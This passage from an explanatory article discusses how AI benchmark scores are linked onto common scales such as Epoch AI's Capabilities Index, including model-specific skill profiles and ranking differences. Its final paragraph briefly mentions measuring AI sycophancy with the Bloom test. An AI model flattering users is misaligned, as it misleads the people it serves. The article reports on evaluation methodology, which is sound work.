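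Ho and colleagues also use only the average score on each benchmark, because results for single questions are often unavailable. They therefore can't detect faulty questions by looking for ones that strong models fail and weak models pass. The benchmarks' weights are somewhat arbitrary too. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same.

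### One number for many abilities

The linking example assumed that a model has the same ability on both tests. Suppose instead that the old test was general and the new one covers programming, where the old model's ability is only −0.5. Its score of 27% then means that the new test has a difficulty of 0.5, and the newcomer's score of 50% means that its programming ability is also 0.5. The example's estimate was twice as high because it included the old model's weakness at programming in the difficulty of the test.

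Real models do have such profiles. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed almost the same data and found two components that explain most of the variation in scores. One was general ability, and he called the other "Claudiness", which meant being good at programming but poor at images and mathematics.

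In general, however, a single number works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. The tasks in MACEval show a similar pattern. Results in text comprehension, algorithms and programming correlated with each other at above 0.81 on average, while arithmetic was only weakly related to the rest.

LLMEval-Fair and the ECI can both give comparable scores for years and still rank models differently. GPT-5 set a new record on the ECI in August 2025, but it is only 11th on LLMEval-Fair, behind the older DeepSeek-V3. These results could both be right, because LLMEval-Fair consists of academic questions, while the ECI draws on many benchmarks and, as Ho and colleagues admit, probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

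Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. It is more plausible that a single ability explains scores within one of these fields, but each index has fewer benchmarks to link. Assuming a single ability makes little sense for tests such as Bloom, because a model's rate of sycophancy need not rise or fall with its general ability. A common scale for such tests would require results from models that took several sycophancy tests with the same judge and the same agent playing the user.
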